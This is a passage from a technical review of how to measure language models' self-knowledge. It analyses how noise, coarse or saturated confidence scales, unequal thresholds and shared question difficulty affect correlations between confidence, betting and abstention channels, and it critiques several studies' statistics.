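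Model size may matter too. Kumaran's models without extended reasoning had at least 27 billion parameters where the size is public, while Moon's main set had at most 8 billion. Moon also tested eight other models with 7 to 32 billion. When the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct, Qwen3 14B followed the threshold much better than the smaller models did. It scored 0.46, where 1 is perfect, and they averaged 0.037. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 percentage points. A larger model may therefore be able to follow the threshold when given a probability without applying it to its own uncertainty.

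The prompts for abstaining also differed. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the prompt for the main abstention test set no numerical threshold, so each model could apply its own. A model that always abstained below 0.4 confidence would look consistent in that test but would seem to ignore the instructions in Moon's. When the researchers did set thresholds, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, though not always at the right level. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when told to abstain only below 10% confidence. Its decisions could still have closely matched a ranking of the questions by its confidence, which is all that a convergence index measures.

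## When do channels disagree although the model has self-knowledge?

Channels can correlate weakly even when a model knows its chance of being right on every question and every channel reflects that chance. Their signals may be noisy, take only a few values, switch from no to yes at different levels of confidence, or stay near the top of their scale. Each of these limits how strongly two channels can correlate, and a researcher can calculate that limit. A low convergence index counts against self-knowledge only if it falls well below what these limits allow.

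### Noise

Reliability is how closely a channel agrees with itself when the researcher repeats the measurement. If a signal is the sum of the quantity it reflects and random noise, S(i) = T(i) + E(i), its reliability is

Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

If two channels reflect the same T and their noise is unrelated, their correlation equals the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the correlation is √(0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.45, and it falls short of 1 only because of noise.

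Spearman's correction for attenuation reverses the calculation. It divides the observed correlation *r*₁₂ by the ceiling:

corrected *r* = *r*₁₂ / √(*r*₁₁ × *r*₂₂),

where *r*₁₁ and *r*₂₂ are the reliabilities. An observed correlation of 0.30 between the two channels becomes 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67.

The corrected value can be very imprecise. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a standard error that includes the uncertainty in the reliabilities. If *s*, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard errors of the observed correlation and the two reliabilities, its square is

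*s*² / (*r*₁₁*r*₂₂) + *r*₁₂² / (4*r*₁₁*r*₂₂) × (*s*₁² / *r*₁₁² + *s*₂² / *r*₂₂²).

With 200 items, the usual approximation gives standard errors of about 0.065, 0.053 and 0.060 in the example. The corrected correlation of 0.67 then has a standard error of 0.16 and a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.98. The formula assumes that the three estimates are independent, which may not hold if they come from the same replies.

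The correction assumes that the noise in one channel is unrelated to the noise in the other. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that shared error raises or lowers the covariance between channels by the variance of that error. Suppose a shared quirk gives two otherwise unrelated channels a correlation of 0.20. The correction divides this by 0.45, which more than doubles it to about 0.45, even though the agreement has nothing to do with self-knowledge.

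The researcher also has to decide what counts as repeating a measurement. MIRROR's main experiments ran at temperature 0, where sending the same prompt twice should give nearly the same reply. Reliability measured this way is close to 1, so the correction has almost no effect, even though a small change of wording might alter the signal. Rewording the prompt gives a more realistic estimate of reliability. But the more the wordings differ, the lower the reliability and the higher the corrected correlation, so a researcher who picked very different wordings could raise almost any weak agreement to 1.

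For recent large models, small changes of wording seem to add only modest noise. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 in two wordings on 100 questions, and the two sets of values correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. If another channel were equally stable, the ceiling on the correlation between the two channels would be about 0.86. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was more stable when the request for an answer was reworded (a stability score of 0.986) than when the request for confidence was reworded (0.913). The paper suggests that the answers hardly changed in the first case, so the model then rated nearly the same answers under the same instructions.

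Reliability also depends on the items. If the noise and T each have a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.5. On questions that are all about equally hard for the model, the variance of T might be only 0.25, and the reliability of the same channel would drop to 0.2. *The reliability paradox* describes a related problem in psychology, where tasks that show a robust effect often measure differences between people poorly, which lowers the correlations between tasks. A benchmark made only of very hard questions could likewise give a model with good self-knowledge a low convergence index.

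### Coarse scales

Even without noise, a channel loses information if it has few possible values. Let a model's confidence U be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let a second channel give a yes when U is above a cutoff *c*. The covariance of the two is *c*(1 − *c*)/2, the variance of U is 1/12, and the variance of the yes/no signal is *c*(1 − *c*). Their correlation is therefore

√(3*c*(1 − *c*)).

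At *c* = 0.5, which splits the items at the median, the correlation is 0.87. The same ceiling applies to Spearman's correlation for any signal without ties, because ranks are evenly spaced.

| Share of items with a no | Highest correlation with the full ranking |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 33% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.52 |
| 3% | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.17 |

A few more values remove most of the loss, as long as the model uses them evenly. With *k* equally common values the ceiling is √(1 − 1/*k*²), which is 0.98 for five labels. If the values have unequal shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the ceiling is

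√(1 − *p*₁³ − *p*₂³ − …),

so one very common value does most of the damage.

Models use the 0 to 100 scale very unevenly. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three benchmarks and found that each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42.1% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4%. From these shares alone, the ceilings are √(1 − 0.421³) = 0.96 for GPT-5.2 and √(1 − 0.684³) = 0.82 for Gemini. Ties among the remaining replies would lower the ceilings slightly. The coarse values still ranked the answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.79 for Gemini.

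Dai and Wang also varied the confidence scale and measured the effect with meta-*d*′, a signal detection statistic for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised meta-*d*′ from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.42 to 1.52 for Gemini. Meta-*d*′ was lowest for every model on a 0–5 scale. Replies still bunched near the top when the scale started at 60. A better scale therefore helps a little, but this much coarseness cannot by itself reduce a strong correlation to near zero.

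### Unequal thresholds

Suppose two yes/no channels reflect the same evenly spread confidence but have different cutoffs, *a* and a higher *b*. The correlation between their signals is

√(*a*(1 − *b*) / (*b*(1 − *a*))).

This gives 0.71 for cutoffs of 1/2 and 2/3, the break-even points of MIRROR's opt-out and Ghosh and colleagues' pass rule, respectively. The two channels differ only on the items where the model's confidence lies between the cutoffs, which make up a sixth of the total.

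A change in tone can move a model's threshold much further than that. Kumaran reran the abstention experiment with a neutral prompt that left out the standard prompt's cautionary framing. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's abstention rate dropped from 72.2% to 34.6%. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones under both prompts, so the wording shifted the threshold without removing the information. Even if GPT-4o ranked the questions identically both times, its two sets of decisions could correlate at no more than

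√(0.346 × 0.278 / (0.722 × 0.654)) = 0.45.

Turning a graded signal into a yes or no also makes small changes look larger. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), switching between equivalent prompts moved 4.0% to 9.1% of the answers across a 0.8 threshold.

Noise and unequal thresholds together can make the correlation between channels low even when both channels reflect the same quantity. If two normally distributed signals reflect that quantity with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the model says yes to half the items in one channel and a third in the other, the correlation between the yes/no signals is only 0.28. For comparison, the highest MCI in MIRROR was 0.356, for DeepSeek-R1.

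### Saturation

A saturated channel gives nearly every item a value close to the maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate with another channel. In the data of Ghosh and colleagues, 87.5% of the 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher. If all of those replies had been the same number, the highest possible correlation with a signal without ties would have been √(1 − 0.875³) = 0.57, below the minimum of 0.60 that the researchers had set. The actual limit depends on how the replies were divided among 90, 95, 100 and other values, and on the ties in the other format.

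Saturation can help explain why the numbers correlated at only 0.126 with the confidence labels. It does not explain why they correlated negatively with the choice to answer or pass (−0.069, 95% interval −0.111 to −0.030), because saturation weakens a positive correlation without reversing it. One possible cause is pooling across models. The 15,000 replies appear to combine 500 questions for each of the 30 pairings of model and question set. If the models that gave higher numbers also passed more often, the pooled correlation could be negative even if each model passed mainly on its own less confident answers.

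In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested directly for saturation, fixing the hypotheses and criteria before collecting the data. Seven models from four families answered 524 trivia questions and gave their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, the models stated 95% or more in 91.7% of usable replies, and every model did so in at least 72.4%.

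Cacioli's validity screen sorts confidence into high (50% or above) and low. It rejects a model's signal if more than 95% of replies fall in one category. It can also reject a signal for other reasons, such as high confidence on nearly all the wrong answers. All seven models failed, and two never stated a confidence below 50%.

The screen tests whether the stated percentages are usable with a cutoff of 50%, not whether they rank right answers above wrong ones. A model that stated 95% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one would fail the screen despite an AUROC of 1. The seven models ranked their answers far less well, but their AUROCs of 0.527 to 0.683 show that the few replies below the top of the scale still carried some information.

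Cacioli also averaged the seven models' stated confidence on each question and found a correlation of 0.50 with the question's difficulty. Cacioli takes this as evidence that the models have information about the items that "does not survive the verbalised readout". But the average is calculated from the models' stated confidence, which must therefore contain some of that information. Averaging strengthens the correlation by reducing noise. If each model's confidence correlated with difficulty at 0.21 and the rest of its variation were independent of the other models', the average of seven would correlate at 0.50.

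A researcher can correct for coarse and saturated scales as well as for noise. *Directional nature of the product–moment correlation coefficient and some consequences* describes dividing the observed correlation by the highest one possible given the values in the data. But when a channel is badly saturated, this mostly magnifies chance correlations. If a model skips 3 of 200 questions, the highest possible correlation for its opt-out is 0.21. Dividing by that raises the standard deviation of chance correlations with another channel from 0.07 to 0.34. It is better to find questions that the model skips more often.

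### Formats that change the answers

Changing the format to avoid saturation can also lower accuracy. When Cacioli repeated the test with ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", the saturation largely disappeared, but so did most of the correct answers. Five of the seven models had accuracies between 0.2% and 4.2%, although the abstract counts six models below 5%. Llama 3.1 8B got 65.2% right, but only among the 30.7% of its replies that the program could score.

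The collapse in Cacioli's data is probably due to the prompt's wording. The printed instruction is to classify confidence in "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation, and it includes no request for an answer, so some models may have returned only a label. Another study, described earlier, used the same ten labels but had the model answer first and then showed it that answer. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about labels in general.

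MIRROR has a milder version of the problem, because its models are more accurate when they bet. Wang's control replaced the bet with a confidence rating, which separates the gain due to the prompt's layout from the gain due to betting.

| Model | Effect of the layout | Effect of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +10.3 points | +12.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.6 points | +9.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.0 points | +8.2 points |
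| Mean | +4.0 points | +10.1 points |

Wang attributes 28% of the difference to the layout and 72% to the bet, but these shares are imprecise. The accuracy with ratings comes from 200 questions, and the other two accuracies come from about 125 of them. If we treat the samples as independent, the standard error of each mean effect is about 3 points, so the effect of the layout could be zero, but the effect of the bet is too large to be due to chance alone.

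A difference in accuracy between channels lowers their agreement even when the model judges every answer perfectly. If each channel showed high confidence on exactly the answers that were right in that channel, the three models' average accuracies of 56.6% in free text and 70.7% when betting would limit the correlation to 0.74. For Llama 3.3 70B, whose two accuracies were further apart, the limit would be 0.55. Wang's control compares only accuracies, so it doesn't show whether the ratings and the bets ranked the questions in the same order, and a convergence index would need that information.

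### Artefact or dissociation?

In a real dissociation, the model has information about which answers are right and shows it in one channel, but does not use it in another. The low correlation between the channels is then a finding about the model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) may have found an example in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They gave ten models 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. The models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

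The researchers then had a program decide whether to answer or abstain, using each model's stated confidence and the known penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score at high penalties, scaled by the size of the penalty, from −0.537 to −0.087. Most of this gain could have come from abstaining more often, whichever questions the program picked, because abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which is better than the program achieved for any of the ten models. The improvement therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5 mini had useful information and ignored it. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's internal probability may fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does.

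Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* that GPT-5 mini abstained more often when the prompt offered a reward for abstaining. They tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. Their full prompt asked for a confidence value, listed principles such as honesty and humility, and offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. With this prompt, the model abstained on 44% of the questions, compared with 24% when the prompt left out the payoffs. They also made the model give its best guess after each abstention, to check what it had withheld. With the full prompt, it withheld 64% of its wrong answers and only 19% of its right ones, and the withheld guesses mostly had low stated confidence.

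In a further test, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 points barely changed the share of wrong answers that GPT-5 mini withheld, which went from 48% to 47%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points increased that share to 78%. So the model connects its decisions to its chance of being right, at least on PopQA, but responds far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for a mistake. The near-constant answering in the penalty experiment may therefore be a saturated channel, and when the model almost never abstains, the channel cannot show whether it would have abstained on the right questions.

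Several further measurements can help to tell the two explanations apart.

| What the researcher does | Expected if the low agreement is an artefact | Expected if it is a dissociation |
|---|---|---|
| Averages repeated readings of each channel | Noise cancels out and the correlation rises | The correlation stays low |
| Changes the reward for declining | The model declines its least confident items first | The model declines more or fewer items, regardless of confidence |
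| Uses questions on which both channels vary | A formerly saturated channel begins to agree | The channel varies but still does not agree |
| Fixes the answer before reading both channels | Disagreement caused by changed answers disappears | The disagreement remains |

Averaging *k* readings, each with reliability *r* and independent noise, gives a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Ten readings from each channel would raise two channels' reliabilities from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.91 and 0.87, and the ceiling on their correlation from 0.45 to 0.89. The readings can come from sampled replies or slightly different wordings, but repeating a prompt at temperature 0 adds no information.

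To establish a dissociation, a researcher must show that one channel separates right answers from wrong ones, and that the other varies and gives similar values when repeated, yet does not follow the first. Moon's small models come close to this kind of failure in their decisions, because they largely ignored the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability of being right. But that test measures whether the models can apply a rule and does not show how much they know about their own answers.

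### A signal in only one format

If a model's confidence is informative in only one format, it is debatable whether the model has self-knowledge. A person who knows that an answer is doubtful can usually say so, refuse to bet on it, or look it up. By this standard, a signal that appears only when the prompt asks for a number from 0 to 20 looks more like a learned response to that prompt than self-knowledge. Campbell and Fiske's preference for very different methods supports this objection.

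The answer depends partly on how self-knowledge is defined. In Liu and colleagues' account of metacognition, monitoring guides control, such as the choice of a strategy. A model whose confidence never affects its decisions lacks this control, but self-knowledge requires only the monitoring. If stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on new questions, the model can tell them apart under that prompt, and its failure to skip questions where its confidence is low is a separate weakness. Cacioli similarly treats validity as a property of the model, the prompt and the task together.

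The objection is stronger when the researcher found the format by trying many. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the AUROC of an uninformative signal has a standard deviation of 0.04. The best of 20 unrelated, uninformative formats would reach about 0.58 on average, which is within the range Cacioli found for the seven models. The researcher should therefore choose the format on one set of questions and test it on another. Even if the format passes, the result supports relying on the model's confidence only in that format. A company that measured stated confidence and then let the model decide when to ask for help would be using a channel it had never tested.

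## When do channels agree without self-knowledge?

Channels can agree because they all respond to something other than the model's own chance of being right. The most important example is shared item difficulty, the part of a question's difficulty that is common to most models and that a reader can guess from the question alone. Any reader can guess that naming the capital of France is easier than naming the mayor of a small town in 1911, so a model that bets high on the first question and skips the second may be using only that information.

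### How difficulty produces agreement

Let D(i) be how easy item *i* looks, and scale D and the signals of two channels to have a variance of 1. If each channel correlates with D at 0.7 and the rest of each signal is unrelated to anything else, then

S₁ = 0.7D + E₁ and S₂ = 0.7D + E₂,

and the correlation between the channels is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Five such channels would give an MCI of 0.49, more than any model in MIRROR reached. To match DeepSeek-R1's 0.356, each channel would have to correlate with D at only 0.60. Nothing in this calculation requires the two signals to come from the same model. One model's bets and another model's skips would also correlate at 0.49.

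A few extreme questions can produce most of the agreement between two channels. If a tenth of the questions on a test look trivial and a tenth look impossible, two channels that both rank the trivial ones at the top and the impossible ones at the bottom will have a rank correlation of 0.49, even if their orderings are unrelated within each of those groups and within the remaining 80%. With a quarter of the questions at each extreme, the correlation is 0.84.

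The usual remedy is a partial correlation between the two channels, with difficulty as the control:

*r*₁₂.D = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁D × *r*₂D) / √((1 − *r*₁D²)(1 − *r*₂D²)).

For the two channels above, the numerator is 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0, so the partial correlation is correctly zero. This works only if D is measured perfectly. If the measure has a reliability of 0.6, each channel correlates with it at only 0.7 × √0.6 = 0.54, and the partial correlation is (0.49 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) = 0.28. A researcher could easily mistake this value for model-specific signal, which is information about the model's own chance of success beyond shared item difficulty.

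| Reliability of the difficulty measure | Correlation left after controlling for it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 |

Even an accurate difficulty rating loses information if it is coarse. If difficulty is evenly spread, a rating that correctly sorts items into three equal groups (easy, medium and hard) still leaves a correlation of about 0.10.

If a model has its own information, some agreement should remain after a good control for difficulty. Suppose each channel correlates at 0.8 with the model's true chance of success, and that chance correlates at 0.7 with D. The channels then correlate at 0.64, and at 0.48 after a perfect control for difficulty. The control removes some of the agreement in this case too, because the model's chance of success depends partly on how hard the question is for everyone.

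### Does asking the same question control for difficulty?

Wang writes that using the same question in all five channels "controls for item difficulty". This removes one source of disagreement between channels. If the questions differed, the model might bet on one and skip another only because the first was easier.

The MCI, however, is a correlation across questions, and the questions still differ in difficulty. If a model bets 9 on two easy questions and answers both, but bets 3 on two hard questions and skips both, its bets and skips are perfectly correlated. The difference in difficulty accounts for all of this agreement, even though each question was identical in the two channels. Using the same questions in every channel makes difficulty a common cause of all five signals.

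Holding difficulty constant requires comparing questions that are about equally hard. MIRROR's data would allow this approximately, because a validator model rated every question as easy, medium or hard. Dividing the questions by rating and by their eight domains gives 24 groups, with an average of about 208 questions each. A researcher could correlate the channels within each group and average the results without collecting new replies. Wang reports an analysis that controls for difficulty in the models' predictions on two-domain tasks, but not one for the MCI.

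This objection matters most for DeepSeek-R1. The models with an MCI near zero show little agreement to explain. Either their channels hardly respond to difficulty, or noise and saturation hide the response.

### A shared scale across 20 models

If confidence mostly reflects how hard a question looks, different models should be confident about the same questions. Moran and Whiting tested this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, using yes/no judgements from 20 models on six benchmarks covering factual recall, general knowledge, legal contracts, mathematics and scientific programming.

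In most of the tests, they withheld material that would have helped the model, such as the Wikipedia passage that normally comes with a factual question from SQuAD or the worked solution that comes with a mathematics problem. Before attempting an item, the model said whether it could answer correctly without this material. In a second version, which they ran on every benchmark except the legal one, they showed the model the material, told it that it had answered correctly, and asked whether it could have done so without help.

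On SQuAD, the largest eigenvalue of the correlations between the models made up 0.55 of the total. Moran and Whiting interpret this as a single scale of apparent difficulty on which each model has its own cutoff. Under this interpretation, when two models disagree about an item, the one that says yes is almost always the one that says yes more often overall. The evidence for exactly one scale is weaker than the evidence for a large shared component. The second eigenvalue made up 0.29 of the total, though extreme yes-rates may have inflated it. The first eigenvalue was only 1.9 times the second, and this ratio was higher, at 2.1, on MathBench, a mathematics benchmark where Moran and Whiting see no single scale.

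Correctness also varied largely along one scale, which accounted for about 68% of the variation on SQuAD. A model that judged only general difficulty could therefore predict many of its errors if apparent difficulty matched actual difficulty. To check this, Moran and Whiting gave each item a score on both scales and correlated the two. They then did the same for "contentious" items, on which 10% to 90% of the models were right and 10% to 90% had said yes.

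| Benchmark | Asked before: all items | Asked before: contentious items | Asked after: all items | Asked after: contentious items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.591 | 0.230 | 0.290 | 0.032 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.376 | 0.189 | −0.312 | −0.148 |
| LegalBench | 0.038 | −0.028 | – | – |
| MathBench | 0.209 | 0.000 | 0.360 | 0.344 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.431 | 0.075 | 0.495 | 0.140 |
| SciCode | 0.277 | 0.149 | 0.085 | 0.056 |

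The models' shared confidence was therefore mostly accurate on items that nearly all or nearly none of them could answer, but had little relation to success on the rest. The abstract's claim that the relationship collapses on all benchmarks is too strong. On MathBench it barely weakened when the models were asked afterwards, and on LegalBench there was almost no relationship to begin with.

Some of the drop is automatic, because removing extreme items narrows the range, which lowers almost any correlation. If the items were spread evenly along one scale, dropping the top and bottom tenths would reduce a correlation of 0.591 to about 0.51. Real items often bunch at the extremes, so the automatic loss could be larger. It is also unclear how many SQuAD items the filter removed, since the paper reports 1,015 contentious items but describes a sample of 1,000.

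### Do models know where they differ from each other?

If two models have self-knowledge, each should be more confident than the other on the questions it is better at answering. For each item, Moran and Whiting subtracted model B's yes/no confidence from model A's, and B's correctness from A's, then calculated Kendall's tau-b between the two differences. They call the result pairwise calibration, and it is positive when the more confident model tends to be the correct one.

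Covariances show what this measures. If *c* is a model's confidence and *y* its correctness, then

Cov(*c*_A − *c*_B, *y*_A − *y*_B) = Cov(*c*_A, *y*_A) + Cov(*c*_B, *y*_B) − Cov(*c*_A, *y*_B) − Cov(*c*_B, *y*_A).

The first two terms measure how well each model's confidence predicts its own success, and the last two measure how well it predicts the other model's. If Claude's confidence predicts Gemini's right answers as well as its own, and Gemini's does the same for Claude, the terms cancel to zero, even if each model's confidence predicts its own success well.

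The observed averages were close to zero (0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MathBench). The researchers compared them with two kinds of shuffled data. Shuffling all four columns separately gives an average of about zero, and the observed values were slightly but significantly higher. The other method keeps each model's confidence and correctness together but shuffles the items separately for each model, which preserves the first two terms and removes the last two. The observed average was significantly lower than in these data on every benchmark except MathBench, so each model's confidence must have predicted the other models' success to a considerable extent.

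Differences in overall accuracy could explain the small remainder. Suppose model B answers no to every question and gets every one wrong. Subtracting B then changes nothing, and the pairwise result is A's ordinary discrimination, which may come entirely from shared difficulty. When Moran and Whiting included only pairs with similar accuracy, the average fell to around zero on every benchmark except MathBench.

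This does not prove that the models have no model-specific signal. The comparison of similar models used fewer pairs, and only items with intermediate success and confidence rates. Each judgement was also a single yes or no, so a model slightly less sure of one item than another would usually have given the same answer to both.

In a separate experiment, the researchers obtained more informative judgements by asking one typical model per benchmark, and two on SQuAD, for the same yes/no judgement 20 times at a high temperature. They compared the share of yeses with the average single judgement of all the models, and with a simple classifier that used only surface features of the question, such as its length and whether it began with "what" or "how".

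| Benchmark and model | AUROC of own confidence | AUROC of all models' confidence | AUROC of question features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 |
| MathBench, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 |
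| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 |

In six of the seven cases, the group's confidence predicted whether a model was right better than the model's own confidence did. But averaging over models cancels out their individual mistakes, so the group's confidence can be the better predictor even when the model has some private information. A fairer test would be whether adding the model's own confidence to the group's improves the prediction. On SQuAD, the question features predicted much less accurately than the models' confidence, so GPT-4o's confidence there must have reflected more than the length and form of the question.

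### Solving the problem while judging it

MathBench was the only benchmark where pairwise calibration did not fall when the two models were about equally accurate. Moran and Whiting traced this to pairs in which only one model had been trained for extended reasoning. The median tau in these pairs was 0.129, while pairs in which both models or neither had this training showed no significant effect.

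When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first. The researchers detected this with a program that looked for five features: phrases such as "therefore", mathematical notation, words for steps of a calculation, numbered steps, and a length of more than 120 words. A reply with three or more of these counted as an attempt. The researchers had no labelled examples to test the program on, but they checked a sample of its decisions by hand.

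Moran and Whiting exclude this behaviour from what they call individuated metacognition, which they define as assessing one's capabilities without exercising them. They also argue that the lack of an effect between two reasoning models is to be expected if both were calculating. This is less convincing, because if a model can tell from an attempt whether it can solve a problem, two reasoning models with different strengths should still be confident about different problems. Perhaps the models answered yes to nearly every problem, which would leave few differences to correlate, or did not detect when an attempt had gone wrong.

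The effect of solving the problem on a convergence index depends on the channel. A bet is designed to include an attempt, but other channels are meant to come before an answer. If a model silently works out the answer in all of them, their agreement shows that repeated attempts succeed or fail on the same questions. Unlike agreement due to shared difficulty, this reflects the model's own abilities. But the agreement would probably weaken if the model had to decide without room to work, so it is weak evidence of what the model knows in advance.

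### Predicting errors from the question alone

Another way to estimate the influence of difficulty is to predict a model's errors without using the model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) introduces a four-step measure of this kind, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE).

1. Llama 3 8B answers a set of questions, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
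2. A classifier learns to predict these marks from the model's hidden state, read before the answer. Its AUROC may reflect both the question and the model's own knowledge.
3. Sentence-BERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, turns each question into a vector. A second classifier of the same design learns to predict Llama's marks from these vectors. Its AUROC is the AQE.
4. Subtracting the AQE from the first AUROC gives an estimate of what the model's own state contributes.

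Sentence-BERT can represent a question's topic and form but encodes few facts, and its vectors contain nothing from Llama. The second classifier can still learn that Llama does badly on history, because its training data include Llama's mistakes. The AQE therefore includes shared item difficulty as well as any strengths and weaknesses peculiar to one model that can be predicted from a question's topic or form.

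On six datasets, the AQE ranged from 0.667 to 0.826. Some of this came from question formats that are easy to guess, since Llama answered 73% of Mintaka's yes/no questions correctly but only 40% of those with numerical answers. Errors in the answer keys also contributed. In ParaRel, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is physics, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A classifier can then learn that answers to questions about someone's field of work tend to be marked wrong, whatever the model knows.

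Seo and colleagues also made stricter versions of four datasets by removing question types whose answers are easy to guess, testing the classifiers on topics absent from their training data, or both.

| Dataset | Version | AUROC from the question (AQE) | AUROC from the hidden state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel | New topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 |
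| Mintaka | Original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka | Fewer question types, new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA | Original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA | Fewer question types | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.18 |
| Explain | Original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 |
| Explain | New topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 |

Each difference in the table is calculated from the two AUROCs beside it. The paper instead prints differences of 0.085 for the original Mintaka and 0.122 for the original HotpotQA, apparently because it subtracted values from another dataset, HaluEval.

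Most of the performance above chance on the original datasets was available from the question alone, except on Explain, where the split was more even. The exact contributions depend on an assumption that the researchers state as an approximation:

A(question and model) ≈ A(question) + A(model),

where A is the score, such as the AUROC. AUROCs do not add up in this way. If neither source contains any information, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1.

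Counting only the part above 0.5 fixes this case but not the general problem. Suppose the question alone gives an AUROC of 0.70, the model's private information alone also gives 0.70, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The best combination has an AUROC of only 0.77. Subtracting the question's 0.70 leaves 0.07 for the private information, although that information alone scores 0.20 above chance. If the question alone gave 0.55, the subtraction would leave 0.16 for the same private information.

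In the stricter datasets, the difference rose for ParaRel and HotpotQA but fell for Explain, which asks for longer answers. Seo and colleagues conclude from the increases that the classifiers rely more on the model's own information once the shortcuts are gone. The increases could instead come from the subtraction itself, which gives the model more credit whenever the question reveals less.

The researchers do not apply the AQE to a single confidence score, because one number can hold little information about a question's topic. A convergence index could instead use the prediction from the question as the difficulty measure in a partial correlation. Anything about the question that a small encoder misses would then remain in the agreement between channels. The results come from factual questions, so the method may work differently for problems that need several steps of reasoning.

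### Differences between sets of questions

Calibrating each signal can also create agreement. This helps explain why the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 to 0.83 when Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each combination of model and question set separately.

Calibration replaces a raw signal with the success rate that usually goes with it. If a signal is uninformative within a question set, the best calibrated value for every item is the set's overall success rate. If a model gets 10% right on one set and 70% right on another, two such signals would both be calibrated to 0.1 throughout the first set and 0.7 throughout the second. They would correlate perfectly across the combined items, even though neither would help separate right answers from wrong ones within a set.

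As with differences between domains, if 83% of the variation lay between sets, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.83. Conversely, the raw correlation may be low because pooling models that use the confidence scale differently can hide agreement. Correlations within each combination avoid both problems.

Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether their probes did better than a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only the words of the question. It weights each word by how often it occurs in that question and how rare it is in the others. They counted a probe as informative from the first depth in the network at which it reached an AUROC of 0.65 and kept it at the next depth measured.

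At that first depth, the probe did not beat the word classifier in nine of 11 combinations of model and factual question set. For the 1.5B model on popular subjects, the probe's AUROC was 0.864 and the word classifier's was 0.882. In mathematics, the probe did better in nine of 13 combinations. The word classifier was least useful on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with AUROCs between 0.495 and 0.627.

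Deeper in the network, the best probe beat the word classifier in all 11 factual combinations, by 0.04 to 0.13. The selection rules guaranteed that some probe would do better, because they admitted only combinations in which a probe beat the word classifier at some depth. The probes predicted whether sampled answers would disagree, so the result is only indirect evidence about correctness. But it shows that a probe in the early layers can agree with the consensus among samples because both depend on the wording of the question.

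### Caution and length

A habit of caution can make channels agree across items if it is stronger on some topics than on others. Suppose a fifth of the questions are medical, and a model skips 60% of these but 10% of the others. It also hedges at the same rates, and within each group the two decisions are unrelated. Across all the questions, skipping and hedging then correlate at 0.25, even if the model is just as accurate on medical questions as on the rest. Such a habit may come from training in how to talk about medicine, and comparing channels within one topic would remove its effect.

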